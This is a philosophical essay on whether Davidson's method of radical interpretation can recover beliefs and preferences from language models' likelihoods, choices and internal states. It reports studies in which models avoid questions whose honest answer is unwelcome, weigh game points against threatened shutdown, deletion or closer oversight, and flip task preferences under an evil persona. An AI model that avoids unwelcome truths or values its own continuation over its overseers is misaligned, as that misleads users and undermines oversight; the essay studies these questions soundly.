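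*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out that a system whose goal is not truth may still track truth as a means to its goal, which weakens the case against base models. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that truth is then useful to the system but is not its standard. However, natural selection favoured human brains for survival and reproduction, and people still have beliefs, so selection for something other than truth can't by itself rule out belief. Frankish doesn't require such a standard, and attributes to ChatGPT the belief that the novelist Balzac married in Berdychiv because doing so predicts its answers to many different questions about the wedding.

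Tuned models face the opposite difficulty, which Hofweber and colleagues raise themselves. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose all the raters try to reward truthfulness, but 70 per cent believe the proverb and therefore choose it. By the usual formula, the proverb earns 0.85 more reward than the truth. With β at 0.5, its odds against the truth rise from 6:1 to about 33:1.

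Hofweber and colleagues could reply that truth was still the standard and the raters misapplied it. They raise a similar question about people, and leave open whether perception connects us to the truth or only to how things appear. But this reply makes whether a model has beliefs depend on what its developers intended. Two developers, one wanting truth and the other agreement with the public, could collect identical ratings and produce identical models. Only the first developer's model would have beliefs, and an interpreter could not tell from the log-probabilities which model that was.

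### Wanting to say a truth and wanting it to be true

Suppose the reward has none of these faults and gives 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. When the prompt leaves the truth uncertain, an answer's average reward equals the chance that it is true. Suppose also that the chance of rain is 0.7 and the starting model gives "rain" and "no rain" equal probability. With β at 0.1, the best tuned model gives "rain" a probability of 0.98. The log-odds of "rain" have risen by 4, and multiplying by β gives 0.4, the difference between the average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3. An interpreter who knew β and the starting probabilities could therefore recover the chance of rain from the tuned model's probabilities, even though the model nearly always says "rain".

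What the interpreter recovers this way is like a credence, and nothing in it indicates whether rain would be welcome. "It will rain or it won't" would earn the full reward every time, so a ranking by this reward would put tautologies first, where Davidson's method puts them at the neutral point. (Developers also reward informative answers, or their models might retreat to saying such things.)

The same holds when the truth matters a great deal. The table gives the reward for each answer to the question of whether a bridge has collapsed.

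| | "It has collapsed" | "It is standing" |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge has collapsed | 1 | 0 |
| The bridge is standing | 0 | 1 |

Training by reward compares the two answers within a row and favours the true one. Davidson asks whether the agent would rather the bridge had collapsed or were standing, which is a comparison between rows. A truthful answer earns 1 in either row, so the rewards give no reason to prefer one state of the bridge to the other. A model trained on them might readily say that the bridge has collapsed, but an interpreter would have to ask about the bridge, not the answer, to learn whether the model would rather it were standing.

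## Can a model show which sentence it would rather have true?

A researcher can test whether a model would rather a bridge were standing by describing both states and making the model choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this method, called forced choice, on 23 tuned models. Each prompt presented two "observations about the state of the world", labelled A and B, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to reply with one letter. The results resemble Davidson's record of preferences between sentences much more closely than log-probabilities do.

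The 500 outcomes included "You receive a kayak", a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently, and swapped the options, because some models favour one letter regardless of which option it labels. The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected the most informative ones, mainly pairs of outcomes that seemed close in value and had so far been compared with few others.

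They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In the theory they used, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the value of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell-shaped normal curve. If a horse has an average value of 1, a kayak has 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the horse 84 per cent of the time.

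### How coherent are the choices?

One check is to count cycles, such as choosing a horse over a kayak, a kayak over a parrot and a parrot over a horse. Tossing a coin for every comparison would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. Larger models also chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit them.

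These figures rule out little besides random answers. A program that always chose the alphabetically first sentence would produce no cycles, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. A harder test is whether the value of a gamble equals the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Mazeika and colleagues tried this with two kinds of gamble. Some stated the odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, while others left the model to estimate them. For instance, "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" is a gamble on which Democrat wins. Suppose only two Democrats could win, with utilities of 2 and 1, and the model thinks the first is three times as likely to win as the second. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, applied to a disjunction of candidates, the sentence should have a utility of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75. For both kinds of gamble, the gap between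 the fitted utility and the weighted average was smaller in more capable models. Where the prompt left out the odds, the size of the gap had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

An alphabetical program would fail this test, so the result is better evidence of preference than the lack of cycles. But the result is only as reliable as the probabilities used in the test. If a researcher could choose them freely, any utility between 1 and 2 would fit the election example. The scale of the fitted utilities also depends on how often the model's choice between two outcomes changes, and a gamble's utility on that scale need not equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

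Coherence may also depend on the form of the question. If a person would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, she should pay $20 to exchange the clock for the lamp. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for such amounts about a described person and found that no single utility function fitted the answers well. This doesn't contradict the forced-choice results, because the models were judging someone else's preferences and had to give amounts.

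### When the answer is always "A"

Even the best models sometimes gave the same letter when the options were swapped. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it took the money both times, and with $1,000 the car. The researchers concluded that models use a fixed letter to express indifference, much as a person choosing between two equal things might always take the first. Counting such answers as an even split also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

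Another explanation fits the car example equally well. If "A" gets a bonus, GPT-4o will answer "A" both times whenever the options differ by less than the bonus, even if it values one slightly more. The car might then appear to tie with both $3,000 and $4,000, even though $4,000 beats $3,000. If the car were really tied with both sums, they would be worth the same. The difference between real and apparent ties matters for Davidson's method, which relies on ties to identify words such as "not".

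Log-probabilities can help detect a small lean towards one option. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.95 when it stands for the car and 0.90 when it stands for the money. The log-odds of "A" are then 2.94 and 2.20. If the bonus for "A" adds the same amount to both, the model's lean towards the car is half the difference, or 0.37. Ten sampled letters in each order would probably be nearly all "A" and would not reveal the lean.

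Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, likewise estimated position bias separately when they fitted preferences between tasks and questions. Six of their 20 models would have chosen the option in one position at least 76 per cent of the time when two questions were equally attractive. More capable models had fewer preference cycles, but when the models with strong position bias were left out, this trend weakened for questions and was no longer statistically detectable for occupational tasks. Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, they think an inconsistency counts as incoherence even if position bias causes it. That is reasonable for measuring how consistently a model chooses, but an interpreter looking for a preference behind the choices has good reason to remove the bias first.

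Changes in wording affected the results less. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions in the middle of long programming tasks. For both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, the model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions.

### What the options mean to the model

Forced choice assumes that the subject understands the options as the experimenter does, an assumption Davidson questioned in experiments on people. It is unclear what "You receive a kayak" would mean to a model, which can't use or store one. The model might take "you" to mean itself, the user or an imaginary person answering a questionnaire. Stable answers across translations don't settle this, since a model could misunderstand the sentence in the same way in every language.

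The word "prefer" raises the same problem. An experimenter who asks in English which outcome the model prefers assumes that the model understands the question. Davidson's interpreter can't ask this, because he doesn't yet know which of the agent's words means "prefer".

Even if the model understands every sentence, its choices may not measure what researchers think they measure. Mazeika and colleagues estimated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the prompt calls the options observations, so the model may compare them as pieces of news, and in Jeffrey's theory, how welcome news is depends on how surprising it is. If the model expects American patients to recover anyway, news that ten of them have been saved is less welcome, even if the model values all lives equally. To separate value from expectation, an experimenter would also have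 to ask about the negations, such as the news that the patients have not been saved.

### A preference or a typical reply?

The letter "A" is also an utterance with a likelihood, so a model could choose it by predicting what somebody would say. Mazeika and colleagues used the same kind of prompt to simulate politicians, beginning with words such as "You are Joe Biden". The utilities they fitted for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. These rankings are orderly and plausible, but nobody would take them all for the model's own preferences. A model that predicted the answers of one consistent character, such as a helpful assistant, could produce an equally orderly ranking.

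Instructions can also replace the preference a model showed before. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used models' choices to estimate what they would pay for particular features. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to answer as a student looking for the most budget-friendly option, price alone predicted every choice it made.

A model may even adopt a preference that nobody has expressed. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told two models about two invented currencies of equal value, Tanas and Tenits, and said that people had been found to prefer 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. Anyone would take the larger sum, so this isn't evidence that people prefer one currency to the other. The models still tended to favour the currency people had chosen.

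Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked inside two models for something that works like a preference. They had each model choose between tasks, fitted utilities to its choices, and searched its internal activity for a pattern that predicted those utilities. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the pattern's predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at about 0.87. Strengthening the pattern on the words of one task and weakening it on the words of the other changed how often Gemma chose the first task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. Random patterns of the same strength had no effect.

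So the choice depends on an internal state that ranks the options, and the researchers can change the choice by changing that state. This is better evidence than the letter alone. But the state changes with the character the model is playing. It ranked harmless tasks above harmful ones under the default assistant, and the order reversed under a prompt for an evil character. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences common to all the characters and found no clear sign of one. They may therefore have found how the model represents the preferences of whichever character is speaking.

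Davidson would probably have agreed. He accepted that a computer could represent ends without having any, and he thought an interpreter needs to know how a system has dealt with the world before crediting it with ends of its own. Even without requiring that history, we can want evidence beyond the model's answers, because a preference for one sentence being true over another should make some difference to what the model does.

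### Choices with consequences

An agent can show a preference by making a sentence true. Earlier comparisons of what models say with what they choose often used only hypothetical cases. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, compared the general principles models state with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that a model deciding whether to divert an imaginary tram has no reason to think any tram will move.

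In the paper's own experiments, the models had to do the task they chose. In one experiment, they chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as putting 20 or 40 words in alphabetical order. Most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones with the same length of output, such as inventing metaphors, so they were not just avoiding long answers. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. They would choose such a question only about 14 per cent of the time over an otherwise similar one without an unwelcome answer.

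Each of these choices observably makes a sentence true. If the model picks the shorter list, "The model sorts 20 words" becomes true and "The model sorts 40 words" does not. But all these sentences are about what the model writes, so the choices may still express a preference about what to say rather than about what is true. For example, the models' favourite questions were what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions, which were derived from texts that models had written when free to write anything. A model that favoured the text it was most likely to produce would choose them too.

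With tools, a model can make more sentences true, because it can create files, run programs or send messages. Wang and colleagues gave models free time, sometimes letting them only write and sometimes giving them a command line and web access. When they could only write, the models behaved alike, and a labelling program classed 336 of their 400 essays as contemplative. But with tools, GPT-5.4 read astronomy news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns. What a model writes about in its free time is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do with tools.

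Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had preferred in forced choices. They asked models for essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry was judged the best. In one version the outcome ranked high in that model's fitted utilities, and in the other it ranked low. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which version each came from. The table compares the effect of changing the outcome with the effects of other changes to the prompt.

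| Difference between the prompts | How often judges preferred the work from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| High-ranking outcome, or low-ranking outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", or "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

How highly a model ranked an outcome made no detectable difference to its work, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve it. The appeals did improve it, so the models had not already been doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences models express in forced choices do not motivate them the way similar preferences motivate people.

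The result is strong evidence that the rankings don't carry over to effort, but weaker evidence that the models lack the preferences, because action depends on belief as well as desire. A model has no reason to try harder, even for an outcome it wants, if it thinks the sponsor is fictional or that extra effort would hardly improve the chances. The poorer work for harmful outcomes suggests that the models didn't ignore the sponsor altogether, although harmful words in a prompt might lower quality by themselves. In an online discussion, *do llms have desires*, a commenter acknowledged that it is hard to tell a model that human lives depend on an essay while keeping the task realistic. One reply noted that researchers also have to avoid hinting at the behaviour they hope to see.

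Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving advice and refusing are close to the original question of what the model prefers, so the match should be closest there.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models would give up points in a game to avoid a penalty or gain a reward. Choosing the number 3 earned three points, but the prompt said that the model would then suffer a consequence such as shutdown, deletion or closer oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In the reward version, choosing 2 would earn the model free time. A model that cared about the consequence should have given up points more readily as the stakes rose. Of 48 combinations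 of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and only five showed what the researchers regard as meaningful coherence. But the prompt also told the model that its goal was to maximise points, so a model that kept choosing 3 may just have been following instructions.

An interpreter who knew a model's beliefs could work out more from its decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how probable an illness was and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and the doctor cannot defer, a rational doctor will diagnose the illness whenever its probability exceeds 0.2. Yamin and colleagues inferred from the models' probabilities and decisions how bad each outcome would have to be for those decisions to be rational.

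The inferred costs fitted between 61 and 82 per cent of each model's decisions, while the costs the models stated fitted between 24 and 60 per cent. Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose the inferred costs to match the decisions, but it is large enough to cast doubt on the stated costs. When the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less and the inferred costs changed too. This is a problem for methods like Ramsey's, which keep a model's desires fixed while finding out its beliefs.

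### A test of Davidson's conditions

No published study appears to have checked whether a language model's preferences satisfy the conditions of Davidson's method. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests whether choices between gambles meet four standard conditions, including transitivity, but none of these conditions specifies how a sentence should rank against its negation. The election gambles of Mazeika and colleagues come closest to such a check, since "A Democrat wins" is in effect a disjunction.

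A direct test would apply the forced-choice procedure to logically related sentences. The researcher would present each pair in a separate conversation, in both orders and several wordings, ask "Which would you rather learn is true?", and let the model answer that it has no preference. The researcher would then check the three conditions that a raw likelihood ranking fails, which depend only on the ranking order. Tautologies, such as "The museum is open or it is not open", should tie with each other. A sentence and its negation should never both rank above the tautologies or both rank below them. A disjunction of incompatible sentences should rank between its parts.

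If the model ranked the sentences at random without ties, it would pass each check on a negation or a disjunction a third of the time, so one success would be weak evidence. The rule for negations would also detect a model that responds to pleasant and unpleasant words. Such a model might rank both "The town will flood" and "The town will not flood" below a dull remark about a museum, because both mention a flood.

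The researcher could also use numerical utilities to test whether the model's preferences imply consistent beliefs. Suppose a hospital, a library, a casino and several other applicants are competing for a grant that only one can get, and the model's answers yield these invented desirabilities, with tautologies at 0.

| Who gets the grant | Desirability |
|---|---|
| The hospital | 6 |
| The library | 2 |
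| The casino | −2 |
| The hospital or the library | 3 |
| The library or the casino | 1 |

The value of 3 lies a quarter of the way from the library's 2 to the hospital's 6, so the model must assign the library three times the hospital's probability of winning. The value of 1 likewise implies that it assigns the library three times the casino's probability. The hospital and the casino must then be equally likely to win, so "The hospital or the casino gets the grant" should have a desirability of (6 − 2) / 2 = 2. The researcher can check this prediction without knowing anything about the grant. She can also ask the model how likely each applicant is to win and see whether its answers match these ratios.

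A failure only in the numbers would be hard to interpret, because the fitted scale might be at fault. A failure in the order of the sentences would be more serious, unless the model had misread the negations. A pass would show that the answers have the structure of preferences, but a model playing a consistent character might also pass. The researcher could therefore repeat the test with different characters, and with choices that an agent carries out using tools.

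This test still relies on the researcher knowing English. To try the method as Davidson described it, the researcher could replace every word in the record with a code and give the result to a colleague, who would have to work out which code means "not both" from the preferences alone.

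## Can Davidson's interpreter use likelihood data at all?

An interpreter of the kind Davidson imagined can use a language model's likelihoods, but only as clues to how some speaker would answer questions, and only if she can also find out what prompts that speaker's words. Replying to critics who took him for a strict behaviourist, Davidson wrote that for anyone who wants to know everything about language there are "no a priori limits on what evidence may be relevant". That leaves open what likelihoods are evidence of. A sceptic could say that they are useless to an interpreter because they record no attitude. Someone more hopeful could treat them as evidence of what the model would assent to. They might instead be evidence of someone else's attitudes, such as those of the people who wrote the training text or a character the model plays. Some philosophers think that no record of behaviour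 is enough, and that an interpreter has to look inside the machine.

### Attitudes to sentences

In *Expressing Evaluations*, Davidson separates what a speaker wants to do to an audience from the speaker's attitude to the sentence. Someone who tells a man "You are a bull" may be calling him stubborn, joking that he expects share prices to rise, or hinting at knowing when his birthday is. The literal meaning is the same each time, and Davidson argues that no convention ties it to any of these purposes. An interpreter who knew only why people utter a sentence would therefore not know what it means. She needs to know whether they hold it true or would like it to be true.

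A base model's log-probabilities mix together everything that leads people to write a sentence, including the wish to insult, amuse or sell. They therefore depend heavily on the attitudes that Davidson's interpreter has to set aside.

Sincere assertion is only one sign that someone holds a sentence true. A woman who reads "Wet paint" on a bench and sits somewhere else shows that she accepts the sentence without saying anything. In a footnote to his essay on Turing, Davidson adds that two speakers of the same language need only be disposed to hold the same sentences true, not to utter the same words in the same conditions. A model might meet this requirement despite very odd habits of speech, or fail it even though it phrases things as people do.

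### Testing the choice of data

Davidson remarks that a wrong way of detecting preferences would yield nothing intelligible, so the interpreter can test her choice of data. She can treat any measure as a record of preferences and run Davidson's procedure on it. If no word can be interpreted as "not both", or the credences fall below 0 or above 1, she tries another measure.

An earlier section showed that the search for "not both" fails when it uses log-probabilities. So log-probabilities are not preferences about truth, but they may still be evidence of something else.

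An interpreter who can adjust the figures after every failure, by dividing by length or dropping awkward sentences, could end up with a measure that passes only because her adjustments made the result intelligible. She should choose the measure first and then test it on new sentences.

### From likelihood to assent

A likelihood can be evidence of an attitude even though, as the sceptic rightly says, it doesn't record one. In the same way, a trail of footprints that bends round a puddle is good evidence that the walker saw the puddle. How strongly an utterance indicates a belief depends on how much more often people produce it when they have the belief than when they don't.

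Suppose shop assistants say "We're shut" to half the people who try the door when they believe the shop is shut, and to one in fifty, perhaps as a joke, when they believe it is open. Hearing the sentence then multiplies by 25 the odds that the assistant believes the shop is shut. Assistants may say "Have a nice day" far more often, but if they say it equally often whether they believe the shop is open or shut, it is no evidence of which they believe.

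A log-probability gives only the overall frequency. If half the assistants believe the shop is shut, "We're shut" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.26. It would have the same probability if every assistant said it to 26 per cent of people regardless of belief. The sceptic is therefore right about sentences scored in a single context. To learn more, the interpreter has to vary something that ought to affect belief and see how the likelihoods change.

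Asking the model whether a sentence is true makes such comparisons easier, because most of the reasons people have for volunteering the sentence don't affect the answer. A field linguist hears only one reply to each question, but the model's interpreter can also see how probable every other reply was, and can ask the question again from exactly the same starting point. She still has to allow for any bias towards "yes", which may reflect the model's attitude to its audience more than its attitude to the sentence.

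### What the words respond to

In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to tell which is which. In 1950 Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average judge after five minutes of questioning. Language models now reliably pass short, controlled tests of this kind, according to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). Davidson thought Turing's prediction was probably right but denied that passing would show that the computer was thinking.

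Davidson simplified the test by removing the person, so the judge only has to decide whether the machine thinks. Suppose its English is perfect and its answers show knowledge of the world. Davidson accepts that thought must be responsible for them, but the thought may be that of a programmer who knew what the words meant and gave the machine rules connecting words with other words. The judge can correctly read "Dogs bark" on the screen as meaning that dogs bark, even if the machine means nothing by it. She sees only typed words, so she can't tell whether the machine's use of "dog" has any connection with dogs.

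An interpreter who starts from nothing can't overcome this problem by asking a text-only model more questions. To find out whether "Gavagai" depends on rabbits, she has to present the model with a rabbit, which she can do only by typing that one is running past. To type that, she would already need to know the word for rabbit in the model's language.

A camera breaks this circle. The table gives invented log-probabilities for a model that describes what its camera shows.

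| Sentence | Rabbit in view | No rabbit in view | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is a lovely day" | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| "There is a rabbit" | −12 | −18 | 6 |
| "There is no rabbit" | −17 | −19 | 2 |

The remark about the weather ranks first in both situations, so neither ranking shows which sentence is about rabbits. The changes in likelihood between the situations are more useful, but "There is no rabbit" also becomes likelier when a rabbit appears, because rabbits become a more likely topic. The interpreter can distinguish the two sentences by using questions. When a rabbit appears, "Yes" should become more probable after "Is there a rabbit?" and less probable after "Is there no rabbit?"

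Davidson uses triangulation to decide which of a word's several causes it is about. Two creatures respond to something and to each other's responses, and the word is about the nearest cause they share. For example, a rabbit reflects light, the light produces an image file, and the file affects the network. If the interpreter looks at the field while the model receives the image, they share the rabbit but not the file, so "rabbit" refers to the rabbit. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts views of models partly by whether they trace reference to internal or external causes, and Davidson clearly traces it to external ones.

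Davidson also thought that sensors were not enough. A computer might come with a program and a detector that make it produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range, but he says it can't mean dog by the word if it has never encountered dogs before. He even denied thoughts to an exact physical copy of himself, created by lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp, because the copy would have no past. Many readers will find this hard to accept, and if they reject it, the model's present responses to rabbits matter more.

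Even if we keep the requirement, it is unclear what would satisfy it. Davidson says that a thought about squid must "somehow" trace back causally to squid. A model's training text traces back to squid through people who saw them, and photographs do so more directly. But he also says that a machine must have learned from its own causal interactions with the world, and he admits that he can't say exactly what kind of history is necessary. Training on photographs has a fair claim to meet this condition, but training on text alone has a weaker one because other people made all the observations.

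Tools let the model interact with things. Suppose it edits a file, runs a program, gets an error message and edits the file again. The interpreter can open the same file and check whether the model produces "The bug is on line 12" when there is a bug on line 12. This is the three-way interaction among speaker, interpreter and shared object that Davidson asked for, although the shared objects are files and programs rather than physical objects.

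Live data also let the interpreter test for something else Davidson required, the idea of error. He thought a creature has concepts only if it can recognise that it may be wrong, as people do when they say "I thought it was an oasis." If a model connected to a thermometer only repeats the reading, its word "temperature" could refer to the number in the data feed. The interpreter can let the sun shine on the sensor and show the model this through a camera. If the model then answers that the thermometer reads 30 degrees but the air is probably cooler, it is distinguishing the temperature from the reading. One such answer might copy what people write about thermometers in the sun, but copying would be a harder explanation to defend if the model consistently made this distinction when the sensor had unfamiliar faults.

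### Whose attitudes?

Without such links to the world, the best candidates for the interpreter's subject are the people who wrote the training text. A base model's sentences may get their meaning from those people. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call the view that models only pass on human content "bibliotechnism". In reply to the objection that models produce new text, they argue that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from text that people wrote.

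Lederman and Mahowald find a harder problem in new names. Suppose a model designs a small garden robot and calls it Pellworth. No writer of the training text ever used "Pellworth" for this robot, so the name can't have inherited its reference from them. The obvious explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to the robot. Interpretationists such as Dennett can accept this explanation, because they attribute beliefs and desires wherever doing so makes good sense of behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism doesn't require a system to be conscious or highly intelligent to have beliefs and desires.

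Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's names connect to chains of human communication, but holds that its outputs can have meaning and truth-value through its designers' intentions. The designers resemble Davidson's programmer, who supplies the meaning from outside. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject even this kind of meaning, arguing that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention that models can't plausibly have. Davidson also thought that a speaker must intend his words to have a certain meaning for his hearers. But he would not assume from the start that a model lacks such intentions, because intentions are among the things an interpreter has to discover.

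Another candidate is the character that seems to be speaking. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that this character is an illusion. A data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and one in Virginia the next, with only the transcript connecting them. Birch compares this to a clinic where patients see a different doctor each time, and passing a full transcript between the doctors doesn't make them the same doctor.

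Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that two running copies of a model, unlike two doctors, respond to a transcript in exactly the same way. They concede that this doesn't cover conversations in which different models handle different steps. Their main reply is that the user and the model create the character together, so it was never inside a model. Two players of *Dungeons & Dragons* create a ruthless queen and a bard in the same way, through what they say and how they respond. Keeling and Street also compare the character to a glider in the Game of Life, a shape that travels across a grid although each square only switches on or off. They hold that the glider is real because we need it to predict the grid efficiently, and that the character and its beliefs are real for the same reason.

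Usefulness in prediction may be too weak a test for having mental states. Lecture slides from Sorbonne Université describe a "Reality Requirement" proposed by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Roughly, a thing has no mental states if something distinct from it explains its behaviour. A puppet may be easy to predict as a jealous husband, but the puppeteer's plan explains what it does. The ruthless queen seems to fail for the same reason, since we can predict her behaviour from the player's intention to be ruthless. Whether a chatbot's character fails depends on whether anything plays the puppeteer's role. If the model itself has goals and plays the character to achieve them, the interpreter should look for those goals. If the model only continues text, no player has the attitudes instead, and the case for attributing them to the character is stronger.

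*Fictionalism about Personas* argues that such characters are fictions generated by the model, and that realists can't explain how training would give the model the character's mental states. But we may not be able to tell from the evidence which view is right. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) complain that researchers apply the idea of role-play inconsistently, and that it is unclear what the different versions predict.

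The choice of subject affects how an interpreter may collect her data. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" tied to the memory of a single conversation. If so, researchers who ask each question in a new conversation would be questioning thousands of subjects once each, while Davidson's method needs many answers from one agent. Keeling and Street's point about copies helps, because subjects that start from the same model and the same text begin with the same dispositions, so an interpreter can reasonably pool their answers. If the conversations have gone in different directions, she must first check that the speaker has stayed the same.

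### Charity towards a crowd

Millions of people who disagreed wrote a model's training text, but that alone doesn't stop an interpreter from applying the principle of charity. Suppose three equally large groups answer questions about a harbour town.

| | Is the ferry running? | Is the bridge open? | Are both true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | Yes | No | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
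| Share answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

If the interpreter counts a sentence as held true whenever "yes" has a probability above one half, a model that matches these groups accepts each claim but rejects their conjunction. If she instead treats the shares as credences, they are coherent. An average of consistent people's answers always obeys the laws of probability, provided the same mix of people answers every question, so coherent credences don't show that there is a single believer.

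In practice, a prompt can change which speakers a model assumes, as the goldfish example showed. If the mix of speakers changes from question to question, the model can give incompatible answers even if each speaker is consistent.

Desires are harder to pool than beliefs. Suppose one writer has a credence of 0.5 in a sentence, with desirabilities of 1 for the sentence and −1 for its negation. Another has a credence of 0.9, with desirabilities of 1 and −9. Both fit Jeffrey's theory. If we put their desires on a common scale, the average credence is 0.7 and the average desirabilities are 1 and −5. But from those desirabilities, Davidson's formula gives a credence of 5/6, or about 0.83, rather than 0.7. So averages over many writers can resemble one person's beliefs more easily than they can resemble the beliefs and desires of one coherent agent.

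An interpreter who applies charity about truth to raw likelihoods can be misled. If writers mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, an interpreter who knows no English may assume that the colour word that most often describes bananas names their usual colour, and so take "green" to mean yellow. Charity is a presumption about what speakers believe, so the interpreter has to apply it to the sentences they accept when asked.

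Chalmers (2025) suggests in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a model whose answer changes with the prompt makes different judgments at different times. Davidson's work on irrationality offers another description. It explains self-deception by dividing a mind into partly independent groups of attitudes, so that a person can believe each of two contradictory things separately without believing the contradiction. The groups belong to one mind because they share so many attitudes. For example, someone who deceives herself about an illness still knows what a hospital is.

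A model's characters may share many beliefs too. A villain and a helpful assistant will usually agree that Paris is in France, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences common to the characters they tested. An interpreter might therefore have good reason to attribute many plain beliefs to the model as a whole, but desires only to one character at a time. The interpreter would then have to apply Davidson's method to each character separately, if it worked at all.

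### Looking inside

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis expanded the evidence available for radical interpretation. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how to work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers proposes a version for AI that starts from the network's computations, including its weights, internal activity and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. Nobody could gather such complete information about Karl, but researchers can have nearly all of it about a model, including its log-probabilities.

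Davidson's interpreter has more evidence than Chalmers suggests when he describes her as restricted to behaviour alone. She begins with the speaker's attitude of preferring sentences true, observes the speaker's surroundings, and takes account of the speaker's past. An interpreter with only a list of likelihoods has much less evidence than Davidson allowed, so her failure would not show that his kind of evidence is too narrow.

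Evidence from inside a network can still show things that its outputs don't. Chalmers discusses a 2023 study of a network trained to play the board game Othello. The researchers trained a program called a probe to read from the network's activity whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activity so that the probe read white instead of black, the network made moves that suited a board with a white piece on that square. This is better evidence that the network represents the board than a list of likely moves would be.

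The same survey shows that much work remains. In another experiment, researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't name the tower when asked about Rome. Researchers have also found millions of internal features that seem to correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But an active concept is not by itself a belief or a goal. Chalmers points out that the concepts of killing and humans are active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it.

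Davidson doubted that knowing a system's physical make-up is enough to know what it thinks. An engineer who copied a person molecule by molecule, he says, might know everything about the copy's physical make-up and still have no idea what it was thinking. Probes partly support him. To train one, researchers need to know which statements are true, and they then look for activity that tracks the truth. In effect, they apply the principle of charity to the inside of the network. Chalmers notes that the method works for belief-like states but that there is no obvious way to extend it to goals. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that behaviour is also necessary. To show that an internal state works as a belief, a researcher has to show that it does what beliefs do, and much of what beliefs do is guide action.

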